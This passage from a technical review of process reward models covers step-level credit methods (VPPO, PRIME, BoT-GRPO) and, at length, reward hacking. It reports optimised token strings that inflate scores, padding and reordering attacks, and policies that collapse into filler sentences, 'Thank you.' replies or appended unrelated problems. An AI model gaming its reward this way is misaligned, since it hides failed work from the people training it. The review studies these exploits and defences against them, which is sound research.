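VPPO differs most from ordinary GRPO in the first row, where every solution fails and GRPO gets no training signal. The lower rows are less encouraging because, once more than a third of the solutions are right, the sound steps of a failed solution get a negative advantage again, though it is always less negative than that of the steps that follow.

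A variant of VPPO sets these negative values to zero. It worked better for a policy already trained to follow instructions (44.8% against 44.0% on average) and slightly worse for the two base models. The paper suggests that a stronger policy writes better opening steps, which should be protected more.

### The tree argument

*Save the Good Prefix* also gives a theoretical reason to expect faster learning on hard questions. In its model, a solution is a path through a tree with H steps. The policy chooses between two options at each step, and only one complete path leads to the right answer. An untrained policy chooses at random.

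With a reward only at the end, the policy learns nothing until a rollout takes all H correct turns, which has a probability of 1/2ᴴ. For H = 20, that takes about a million rollouts on average. With a reward for the sound part, half of the first rollouts get credit for taking the first turn correctly. Once the policy has learned that turn, about half of its rollouts also take the second one correctly, and the same happens at each later turn. The paper proves that the number of rollouts needed grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ/H with the end reward, and at most in proportion to H, apart from a logarithmic factor, with the reward for the sound part.

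The proof assumes a PRM that always finds exactly where the path leaves the only correct route. Real PRMs make mistakes, and they look for errors rather than departures from that route. VPPO would therefore reward a true statement that starts a hopeless approach, though the tree counts it as a wrong turn. A trained language model also starts out much better than random. The argument explains why partial credit could help on questions that the policy almost never solves, but the size of the benefit has to be measured in experiments.

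### What VPPO achieved

The accuracies are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 solutions sampled per question. The second GRPO column is the fairer comparison for VPPO because both leave out the standard deviation.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
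| Qwen3-4B (instruction-trained) | 37.1% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

VPPO is ahead by 1.0 to 1.5 points on all three models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the gain comes from one competition, the February 2025 HMMT. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to say how much of a one-point gain is luck, but three gains in the same direction are some evidence of a real improvement. VPPO added only about 10% to the time per update. It also beat two methods that reduce the PRM's judgement to one number for the whole solution. One adds the average step score to the reward for the answer, and the other gives failed solutions a reward based on their share of correct steps.

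VPPO also raised the chance of getting at least one right answer in 128 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance was 59.9% with VPPO and 53.3% with GRPO. The other two models gained 3.5 and 2.5 points. With 8 or 16 attempts, the instruction-trained model did slightly worse with VPPO than with GRPO.

Step splitting was a problem for VPPO. When VPPO rewarded the entire sound part of a solution, the number of steps per solution rose during training. One solution to a problem about linear functions ran to 26 steps, while a policy trained with the fix described below used four. The reward does not grow with the number of steps, but splitting a long step that has an error near its end moves most of its text into the rewarded part.

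The fix is to leave the final tokens of the sound part unrewarded. Withholding reward from as many tokens as the question contains worked best, raising the average for Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.4% to 35.4%. A fixed cutoff of 200 tokens gave 34.9%. It is not obvious why the question's length should be the right amount, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks a principled solution.

Too much credit can also hurt performance. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 gave nearly identical results, but 0.9 lowered the average to 33.0%, below GRPO's. Han and colleagues' results with Cliff suggest the same.

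### When the PRM misplaces the error

Both methods are limited by how well the PRM finds errors. *Save the Good Prefix* tested this on 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers. With the threshold at 0.8, the PRM correctly located the first error in 63.2% of them. It placed the error too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%.

Different PRM mistakes harm the two methods. In the table below, a sound step that the PRM wrongly flags scores 0.1, and a wrong step that it misses scores 0.85. PURE's values use the exact minimum and don't use checked answers.

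| The PRM's mistake | Effect under PURE | Effect under VPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a sound step in the correct solution | The solution's value falls from 0.8 to 0.1 | None, because the answer is right |
| Flags step 2 of the failed solution | The value falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | Step 2 loses its reward |
| Misses step 3 but flags step 4 | The value rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | Step 3, the error, earns 0.5 |
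| Misses both | The value rises from 0.2 to 0.8, level with the correct solution | No step earns a reward |

PURE still works well when the PRM places the error a step too late, because it penalizes every step up to the worst one. It is vulnerable to false alarms in correct solutions and to errors that the PRM misses completely. One bad score out of thirty is enough to give a correct solution a very low reward, so the risk of a false alarm grows with length. VPPO avoids both problems by checking the answer first, but it therefore needs a known answer to every question, while PURE can train without one.

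The same difference affects solutions that correct themselves. If the policy writes "20 minus 12 is 6", then corrects the mistake and reaches 4 dollars, PURE's PRM reward for the solution is still about 0.2, while VPPO gives it the full reward of 1.

VPPO's main risk is placing the boundary too late, because the update then encourages the error. Trimming the end of the rewarded part partly protects against this. The paper counts the PRM's signal as safe in 92.7% of cases, which is too high because it treats the other two kinds of mistake as harmless. For example, if all eight solutions in a group fail and the PRM wrongly flags step 2 in one of them, that step gets an advantage of about −0.23, whereas ordinary GRPO would not penalize it.

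## Attacks and training runs that test whether a reward model can be exploited

Benchmarks such as ProcessBench use a fixed set of solutions, so a PRM that does well on them may still reward bad text that a policy writes during training. Researchers look for these weaknesses with static tests, optimised attacks and training runs.

A static test edits existing solutions and checks whether the score changes when it should. It takes little compute, but it finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test. An optimised attack searches automatically for text that raises the score as far as possible. It can find a worst case, but a policy might never write such text. A training run rewards a policy with the PRM's scores while tracking the policy's real accuracy. It takes the most compute and comes closest to how developers would use the PRM.

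The best-known training runs of this kind did not involve PRMs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then trained policies against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in the large model's score with the curve

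gain = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. On this curve, the whole gain has disappeared by the time d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the decline to policies moving towards text that was rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

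### Edits that should and should not change the score

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied all three kinds of test to PRMs. For the static test, they had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions in eight ways. Four of the edits changed only the presentation. The other four inserted a baseless assumption, changed the numbers in the question, swapped in a different question or removed the question. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and people reviewed those that moved a score by more than 0.5.

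The test covered Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter PRM and one of the same size from Skywork, another Chinese developer. Skywork's PRM predicts the chance of success, so Tiwari and colleagues took its score for the last step as the score of the solution. For Alibaba's PRM, which looks for the first error, they took the lowest step score. These are the average changes:

| Edit | Alibaba 7B | Skywork 7B |
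|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Baseless assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs were almost indifferent to wording, as they should be. Their response to corrupted solutions was uneven.

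The table's figures for solutions paired with a different question conflict with the paper's text. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, with a peak at about −0.8, and Alibaba's largely misses it. But in the table, Skywork's score changes average −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of the solutions can have lost 0.8 or more. Either the text or the table must be wrong, so this comparison is best left aside.

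Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent text more than they verify reasoning. The table only partly supports this. Alibaba's PRM lowered its score sharply for two kinds of corruption. Skywork's PRM changed its score little in response to baseless assumptions, but this may not be a fault. In the paper's example, the edit adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" and the solution then continues as before. An unused assumption need not change the answer, so a PRM that predicts success could reasonably give the solution a similar score. The changed numbers are stronger evidence against Skywork's PRM, because they usually make the answer wrong and its score still fell by less than half a point.

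### Padding, reordering and confident wording

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger static test with edits that a policy might plausibly learn to make. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, then introduced an error near the middle in half of the solutions. Removing unusable cases left 4,687 solutions.

The attacks padded solutions with restatements such as "Let me restate what we have so far", reordered independent steps, and added phrases such as "Clearly" or "By definition". None of these edits changes whether the final answer is right. A solution's score was the average of its step scores. Each cell below gives the fall in the correlation between score and correctness, then the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

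| PRM | Correlation before | Padding | Reordering | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Alibaba 7B | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |

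Confident wording had little effect. The PRMs from Alibaba and DeepSeek were most vulnerable to padding, while Math-Shepherd and Skywork were most vulnerable to reordering. RLHFlow's PRM looks robust because its scores had little to do with correctness even before these changes.

Shihab and colleagues also work out when padding raises an average score. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and the policy inserts m extra steps with an average score of q, the average changes by

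m/(k + m) × (q − r)

Padding therefore raises a solution's average score exactly when the filler scores above that average, as with length normalisation. This favours bad solutions. For example, two filler steps that score 0.7 raise the average of Ana's failed solution by 0.05 and lower the correct solution's average by the same amount. Scores can also become less correlated with correctness without rising overall. Padding lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027 but made its scores a much worse guide to correctness.

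Alibaba's PRM barely reacted to extra words in one study and gave nearly half of the padded solutions a higher score in the other, but the two studies padded and scored solutions differently. Tiwari and colleagues added words inside existing steps and used the lowest step score, whereas Shihab and colleagues added whole steps and used the average. An extra step can raise the lowest score only by changing how the PRM scores the original steps around it. Vulnerability to padding therefore depends on both the PRM and the rule for combining its step scores. The 10% threshold is also relative, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 exceeds it.

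The paper's explanation for the reordering results is less convincing. It proves that adding noise to the scores weakens their correlation with correctness if the noise is unrelated to correctness. But its plot for Math-Shepherd shows the scores of wrong solutions rising while those of right solutions stay roughly the same. That is a bias in favour of wrong solutions, which is worse for training than noise. Some of the effect may also come from faulty edits. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid, mostly because a step now came before something it relied on. The researchers removed the invalid edits they found, but some probably remain among the unchecked solutions.

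### Searching for text that raises the score

For the optimised attack, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME. They then added each string to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 exam that had played no part in the search. The results for strings of 100 tokens were:

| PRM | 2024 solutions, without and with the string | 2025 solutions, without and with the string |
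|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Alibaba 7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

A single string made the smaller Skywork PRM rate wrong solutions as near-certain successes, even on problems the string had not been tuned on. The string consisted mostly of connecting words and formatting, which suggests this PRM relies heavily on the surface features of mathematical writing.

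The larger Skywork PRM's scores hardly changed. The two Skywork models make a fairly good comparison, and they suggest that larger PRMs are more resistant to this kind of attack.

With Alibaba's PRM, the search ended with a lower score than the solutions had without any string. Because the search did worse than adding nothing, its failure doesn't show that no effective string exists. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that using the lowest step score protected the PRM, because text that raised one step's score lowered another's. Eight solutions is also a very small sample. The average score without a string was 0.658 on one exam and 0.287 on the other.

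The researchers also measured how far the text could vary around the string before the score dropped. For Skywork's smaller PRM, the high-scoring region was about 2.2 times as large as the one around a random string. The region was even larger for Alibaba's PRM, although the attack on it had failed, so the size of the region doesn't reliably indicate how exploitable a PRM is.

### Training a policy on the scores alone

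Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM as the only source of reward. One run used Skywork's smaller PRM and the other used Alibaba's.

With Skywork's PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

With Alibaba's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every question with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the PRM to detect.

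The researchers tested how much of the gain under Skywork's PRM came from style. They had the trained policy answer 2025 AIME questions, then had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording the solutions removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The paper attributes this part to style and the remaining 57% to content. Since accuracy barely changed during training, the content portion came from features of the solutions that the PRM rewarded other than better mathematics.

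The 43% also assumes that rewording ordinary text would barely lower the PRM's score. The static test supports this for Skywork's larger PRM, whose score fell by only 0.02, but the training run used the smaller one. If the smaller PRM reacts more to any rewording, the share due to style is lower. If it doesn't, the same edit lowers the score very little before training and a great deal afterwards. Training would then have revealed a sensitivity to style that a test on ordinary solutions cannot detect.

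Alibaba's PRM had resisted the token attack completely, and in the static test it had mostly reacted more strongly to corruption than Skywork's. It still failed within 100 updates, so resistance to the attack did not predict resistance to a trained policy. The attack had to leave the flawed solution in place, where the PRM could still detect the error, but a policy can remove the solution altogether. The static test had the same limitation, since every edited text still contained a full attempt at a problem. Cheng and colleagues had already seen policies earn high scores for replies such as "Thank you.", so a test suite for PRMs ought to include empty and unfinished answers.

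These runs show how easily a policy can exploit a PRM, but the conditions made exploitation especially likely. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so it had very few correct solutions to learn from, and nearly anything that raised its reward was an exploit. The runs also used only a few problems and gave no reward for correct answers. A stronger policy on easier problems could at least raise its reward by solving them correctly.

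### Larger policies and larger reward models

The rerun of PURE by Gadetsky and colleagues removes several of these limits. The policies had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and could already solve many of the training problems. The PRMs had 14 billion parameters, at least twice as many as the policies they scored. The researchers repeated each run three times with different random seeds and planned 532 updates per run.

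The table gives average accuracies over MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Where the policy exploited the PRM, the accuracy is from the last version saved before that happened.

| Policy | Checked answers only | Conventional PRM only | Unsupervised PRM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%, then exploited | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | exploited before any usable version | 54.3% |
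| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | exploited before any usable version | 48.6%, then exploited |

The first row shows that a PRM can fail even when it is roughly nine times the size of the policy. The exploits also changed during training. In some runs with the conventional PRM, Qwen2.5-7B first gave nearly empty replies, then switched to continuing the instructions in the prompt, adding lines that told the reader to define variables clearly.

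But the two specialised mathematics models, which never exploited the unsupervised PRM, ended up more accurate when trained with it than with checked answers. So training does not always collapse when a PRM supplies all the reward, at least over about 500 updates.

ProcessBench scores would not have predicted this result. The unsupervised PRM has an average F1 of about 48 on that benchmark. Alibaba's conventionally trained PRM, which is the same size at 7 billion parameters, has 73.5, yet Tiwari's policy exploited it within 100 updates. The two experiments used different policies and problems, so they don't establish which PRM is more robust, but they show that a PRM can be mediocre at locating errors and still go through a training run without being exploited.

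*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) offers some evidence that larger PRMs give better results. When the PRM had 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 77.6% on MATH-500 rather than 73.8%, and a second policy reached 93.8% rather than 90.4%. These figures measure accuracy after training, and a larger PRM might improve accuracy without being any harder to exploit over a longer training run.

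A still larger scorer failed in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which the policy's accuracy collapsed while its grades reached the maximum. The judge was a general-purpose model with 20 billion parameters, and it was given a reference solution to every problem. It graded whole solutions, so this was not a test of a trained step scorer. Still, one might have expected a judge with reference solutions to give low grades to replies that had turned into memorised filler unrelated to the question.

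Tan and colleagues think the collapse reinforced itself, because rewarding overlong wrong solutions led to more of them. Length rose well before accuracy collapsed, which fits this account.

### Whether step rewards are harder to exploit

Sources disagree on how easily step rewards can be hacked. Roitman (2026) describes PRMs as "harder to hack" in a comparison table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead lists vulnerability to step-level reward hacking as a weakness of process rewards and warns that a policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

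Roitman's view has a reasonable argument behind it. A reward for the final answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound derivation, and a policy can exploit that. Scoring every step could withhold that credit from the guess. OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning With Process Supervision* made the related argument in 2023 that rewarding each correct step directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. Wang, Tian and colleagues also point out that answer checks can encourage models to guess and then fabricate the reasoning.

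This argument depends on the step scorer being accurate on whatever the policy writes, and in the training runs it isn't. It also compares a learned scorer with a program that checks answers, and a policy has far less to exploit in such a program.

The fairer comparison is between a learned scorer of steps and a learned scorer of whole solutions. Learned scorers of whole replies can be exploited. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark of scorers for general conversation. Their most effective attack produced meaningless text with an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's reference answers. All 800 pieces of gibberish scored higher than the reference answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored −3.4, so the reward model did not give high scores to all meaningless text.

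When researchers have compared the two in training, however, the step scorers failed first. *ScalePRM* (2025), which trains scorers that write out their judgements, reports that rewards based on the reasoning process reached their maximum within 50 to 100 updates when there were no rules about format. The run with a learned score for the outcome progressed smoothly until update 400, then collapsed. In the process-reward runs, the policy learned to attempt the given problem, then append an unrelated problem it could solve, and the scorer gave the whole text full marks. With added rewards for individual steps, the policy inflated the number of steps instead. These results agree with Gao and colleagues' earlier experiment on MATH, in which raw step scores ruined the policy but a learned score for the whole solution did no visible harm.

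*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also considers step rewards easier to exploit, but its evidence is weak. It reports that length has a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions, and infers that step signals are noisier and less constrained. Variation in length does little to show whether a scorer would reward empty steps.

On current evidence, Roitman's claim holds only for exploits that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and only while the step scorer remains accurate. When a model is heavily optimised against a learned scorer, direct comparisons support the opposite conclusion.

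### Correcting or defending the scores

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, try to remove the influence of misleading features from a PRM's scores without retraining it. They argue that certain features of the text, such as stock phrases or the length of a step, make high labels more likely in the PRM's training data whether or not the step is correct, so the PRM learns to reward those features. In one of their examples, the PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step stating that x was at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

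Causal Reward Adjustment (CRA) begins by training sparse autoencoders on the PRM's internal activity, to separate it into individual features. The researchers then label steps that are wrong but score highly, and look for features whose activity differs between those steps and all others. To score a new step, the method sets the suspect feature to several different values, has the PRM compute a score for each, and averages the scores:

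adjusted score = Σ (score with the feature set to z) × (how often the feature has value z)

Suppose a step would score 0.9 with the feature active and 0.6 without it, and the feature is active in 20% of steps. The adjusted score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.66 whether or not the feature is active in this step, so including the feature cannot raise the score.

Song and colleagues tested CRA in a search that kept the four highest-scoring partial solutions at each step. Across six combinations of policy and PRM, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, with gains in every combination. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores, which supports the method for picking features.

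However, the correction lowered the scores of wrong but highly rated steps by only about 0.04 on average, so a step with a score of 0.97 would still get about 0.93. That can change which of several close candidates a search keeps, but it would do little to keep a policy from learning to produce such steps during training. CRA also finds its features in solutions from policies that had never trained against the PRM, and a policy in training could start exploiting a feature that nobody had labelled. Song and colleagues did not test CRA in reinforcement learning.

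Joo and Klabjan (2026) show in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that as reasoning gets deeper, prefixes that cannot lead to a right answer become more likely to receive a spuriously high score. Their search method chooses prefixes that still look good under plausible errors in the scores, so the search depends less on a single extreme score. It improved PRM-guided search by 17 to 35% on average without further training.

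Detecting exploits from scores alone has worked poorly. Shihab and colleagues tried to detect their edited solutions using Math-Shepherd's scores. The best method took the lower of the PRM's score and a language-model critic's score, and flagged a solution if this was well above the PRM's score for the unedited version. It caught 19% of padded solutions and 34% of reordered ones, with a false alarm rate of 5 to 6%. The method could not work in this form during training, because there is no unedited version to compare with. Another method needed only the solution and a set of normal scores, but it caught none of the edits because the edited solutions still scored within the normal range.

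*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) tries to strengthen the PRM itself. One model turns correct steps into subtly wrong ones and earns a reward when the PRM accepts them, while the PRM learns to detect the errors. This should help with the kind of fluent but mistaken reasoning that Skywork's PRM rewarded. It does not address the failure of Alibaba's PRM, where the policy wrote only one sentence and that sentence contained no mistake.

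## Combining step scores with checked answers and updating the reward model

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs drift away from the text the PRM was trained on. Selecting solutions by their PRM scores adds to the problem. Suppose the policy writes 100 equally good solutions, and the PRM's score for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the PRM overrates the highest-scoring solution by 0.25. Training then favours text that the PRM overrates, even if its errors on the original text averaged zero.

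Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tracked this decline in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. During training, they paired right and wrong solutions from the policy and checked how often a PRM preferred the right one. A PRM trained on 500,000 extra solutions and then frozen started out fairly accurate but got worse over about 200 updates. When they kept training the same PRM on the policy's new solutions, its accuracy improved, and the policy did better too. The paper shows these results only as curves, with accuracies roughly between 50% and 75%.

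Keeping an ordinary PRM up to date takes a lot of work because every batch needs new step labels. Cui and colleagues estimate that labelling steps with sampled continuations takes about ten times as many rollouts as sampling only whole solutions. Their method, PRIME, needs only the final answers.

### How PRIME gets token rewards from final answers

PRIME uses a type of reward model introduced in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is an ordinary language model, and its score for a solution y depends on how probable it finds the text compared with a second language model, the reference:

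r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π_φ is the probability under the reward model, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the scale. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

r(y) = Σₜ β log [π_φ(token t | text before it) / π_ref(token t | text before it)]

Each term in the sum is the reward for one token. Suppose β = 1 and Ana's solution has reached "20 minus 12 is". If the reference model gives "6" a probability of 0.10 and the reward model gives it 0.02, the reward for "6" is log(0.02/0.10), or −1.61. If the reference model gives "8" a probability of 0.80 and the reward model gives it 0.90, the reward for "8" is log(0.90/0.80), or +0.12.

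The reward model learns with the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary PRM, but each solution has only one label (1 for a right final answer, 0 for a wrong one) and one score, σ(r(y)), where σ is the logistic function. In PRIME's main experiment, the two models start out identical, so every reward is 0 and every score is σ(0) = 0.5. The first update raises the probability of the tokens in right solutions and lowers that of the tokens in wrong ones, with equal weight. If the batch contains Ana's failed solution and the correct one, these effects cancel over steps 1 and 2, which the solutions share, and the rewards first differ at step 3. Ordinary GRPO has a similar cancellation within a group, but the reward model can apply what it has learned to other questions. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found no improvement from extra training on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels.

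The running total of these rewards is a forecast of the final score. Imagine the reference model finishing the solution many times from some point. Over those continuations, the remaining part of the ratio π_φ/π_ref averages exactly 1, because the reward model's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1. Therefore

β log [average of exp(r(y)/β)] = total of the token rewards so far

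This forecast gives extra weight to the best continuations, especially when β is small. Each token's reward is the change in the forecast, so the rewards have the form of potential-based shaping. Such shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the potential is zero at the end of the solution. Here the final potential is r(y), a learned score for the whole solution, so the guarantee doesn't support Cui and colleagues' claim that PRIME's rewards leave the best policy unchanged. If the reward model overrates a wrong solution, the rewards can favour it.

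### What updating adds

In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each question and a program checks the answers. A filter then removes some questions based on the policy's accuracy. The software computes token rewards for the remaining solutions and trains the reward model on them, using the checked answers as labels, and then updates the policy. Each token's advantage combines the token rewards from that point onwards with the checked-answer reward, and each kind of reward has its own baseline.

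Updating the reward model on checked answers can correct its errors. If the policy starts replying "Thank you." because that earns a high score, those replies are marked wrong in the same round, and the update lowers their score. The update does not correct exploits that still reach the right answer.

Cui and colleagues tested PRIME with four reinforcement learning algorithms on a 7-billion-parameter policy. The table gives average accuracies on five mathematics and two programming test sets after 240 updates. (RLOO resembles GRPO, but compares each solution with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.)

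| Algorithm | Checked answers only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |

The first row also compares an updated reward model with a frozen one. Because PRIME's reward model starts out identical to the reference, freezing it would set every token reward to zero and leave only the checked answers. This is a weak baseline, since a frozen PRM would normally have some training first. The PRM trained on 500,000 solutions is a fairer comparison, but the paper gives only curves for it. Surprisingly, starting from the untrained reward model worked much better than starting from that PRM. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because the policy and the reward model began as the same model.

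PRIME made each update about 28% slower, but it needed only 40% as many updates as RLOO to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the time. It was also much faster than VinePPO, which estimates the value of each step from fresh rollouts. In 96 updates of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached 18.8% on MATH-500, while VinePPO took 13.9 hours and reached 18.4%.

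Some of PRIME's benefit may have little to do with credit for individual tokens. In one test, Cui and colleagues used the running total of token rewards only as a baseline for the checked-answer reward, and average accuracy was 36.6%. Adding the token rewards to the return instead gave 37.8%. They conclude that a PRM works better as a source of rewards than as a value function. But with γ = 1, as they assume, the token rewards from any point onwards add up to r(y), the learned score for the whole solution, minus the running total before that point. The two versions therefore differ only by r(y), which is the same for every token, so the extra 1.2 points, if they are not chance, come from that score.

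### A fixed share of the reward

A simpler safeguard is to make step scores a small part of the reward. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 points for a right answer and weights the step scores by 0.5. These weights are meant to prevent a few misjudged steps from lifting a failed solution above a successful one. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose language model, scores each step as correct (+1), uncertain (0) or incorrect (−1), and every step after the first incorrect one gets 0. The method divides these scores by the number of steps and credits each step only with its own score, so adding steps does not increase the return.

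For a group of Ana's failed solution and the correct one, the method gives every step of the correct solution an advantage of about +1.0. The steps of the failed solution get −0.94, −0.94, −1.10 and −1.02. The outcome affects the advantages more than the step scores do, as intended, but the method penalises the sound steps in the failed solution almost as heavily as the error.

The balance changes if every solution in the group fails in the same way as Ana's. The answer reward is then the same for all solutions, so it cancels out, and the method divides the small step scores by their own small standard deviation. The four steps get +0.90, +0.90, −1.51 and −0.30. This is useful if the judge is right, but if the judge is wrong, the 3-point answer reward no longer counteracts its errors. A policy learning hard problems will produce many such groups.

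On held-out AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, a 3-billion-parameter policy reached 9.6% with this mixture and 6.6% with checked answers alone. With four attempts per problem, the figures were 20.6% and 15.1%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the results are only modest evidence for the method.

### A weight that falls to zero

Step scores might be most useful early in training, when successes are rare and the policy has had little time to exploit the scorer. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, published in October 2026, tested this idea on an agent that edits film trailers. The agent, based on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, inspects footage with software tools and then submits its work. It had four types of task:

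- Content Selection: choosing shots
- Narrative Sequencing: putting shots in order
- Rough Cut: deciding where each clip starts and ends
- Fine Cut: adding sound and transitions

The researchers trained the agent for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films, with four attempts at each. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, scored every turn based on the history so far and the tool's response. For the first two task types, a program computed the outcome reward by comparing the result with the real trailer. A different Gemini model provided part of the outcome reward for Rough Cut and all of it for Fine Cut.

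The advantage of a turn was the outcome advantage plus λ times the standardised turn score. One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30, and trained on the outcome alone after that. These are the scores at the end of training:

| Task type | Before training | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Falling λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
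| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent had learned to keep gathering evidence and often ran out of its budget before submitting anything. It made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for the agent trained on outcomes alone. Looking at another frame is often reasonable, so the judge had grounds to approve each inspection, even when the inspections together used up the budget.

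Reducing the weight to zero cut the share of unfinished attempts from 44.1% to 6.2%. The agent still made about 100 tool calls per task, so it kept some of the habits it had learned from the process reward.

On the first three task types, the falling weight averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. That lead comes entirely from Narrative Sequencing, which had 15 test tasks; the falling weight scored slightly worse on the other two types. The main evidence for step scores is therefore Fine Cut, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. Fine Cut tasks took more than 60 turns on average under outcome-only training, and the untrained agent's attempts mixed good and bad turns more evenly than on the other types, so it makes sense that credit for individual turns would help most there. However, Fine Cut is also the only type scored entirely by language models, and the two Gemini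 models may share some preferences about editing.

The researchers chose the interval for reducing λ after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong. A developer with a new task would need to either guess when to reduce λ or decide by watching the outcome reward.

### Counting the process score only when the answer passes

Gating makes the process reward conditional on success. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, applied it to programming, where the check is whether the code passes all its tests:

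reward = format reward + outcome reward + (process score, if the code passes)

The format and outcome rewards are 0 or 1. The process score ranges from 0 to 1 and covers all the reasoning together, so this method does not assign credit to individual steps. The scorer learned from pairs of explanations in which a language model had improved or damaged the reasoning.

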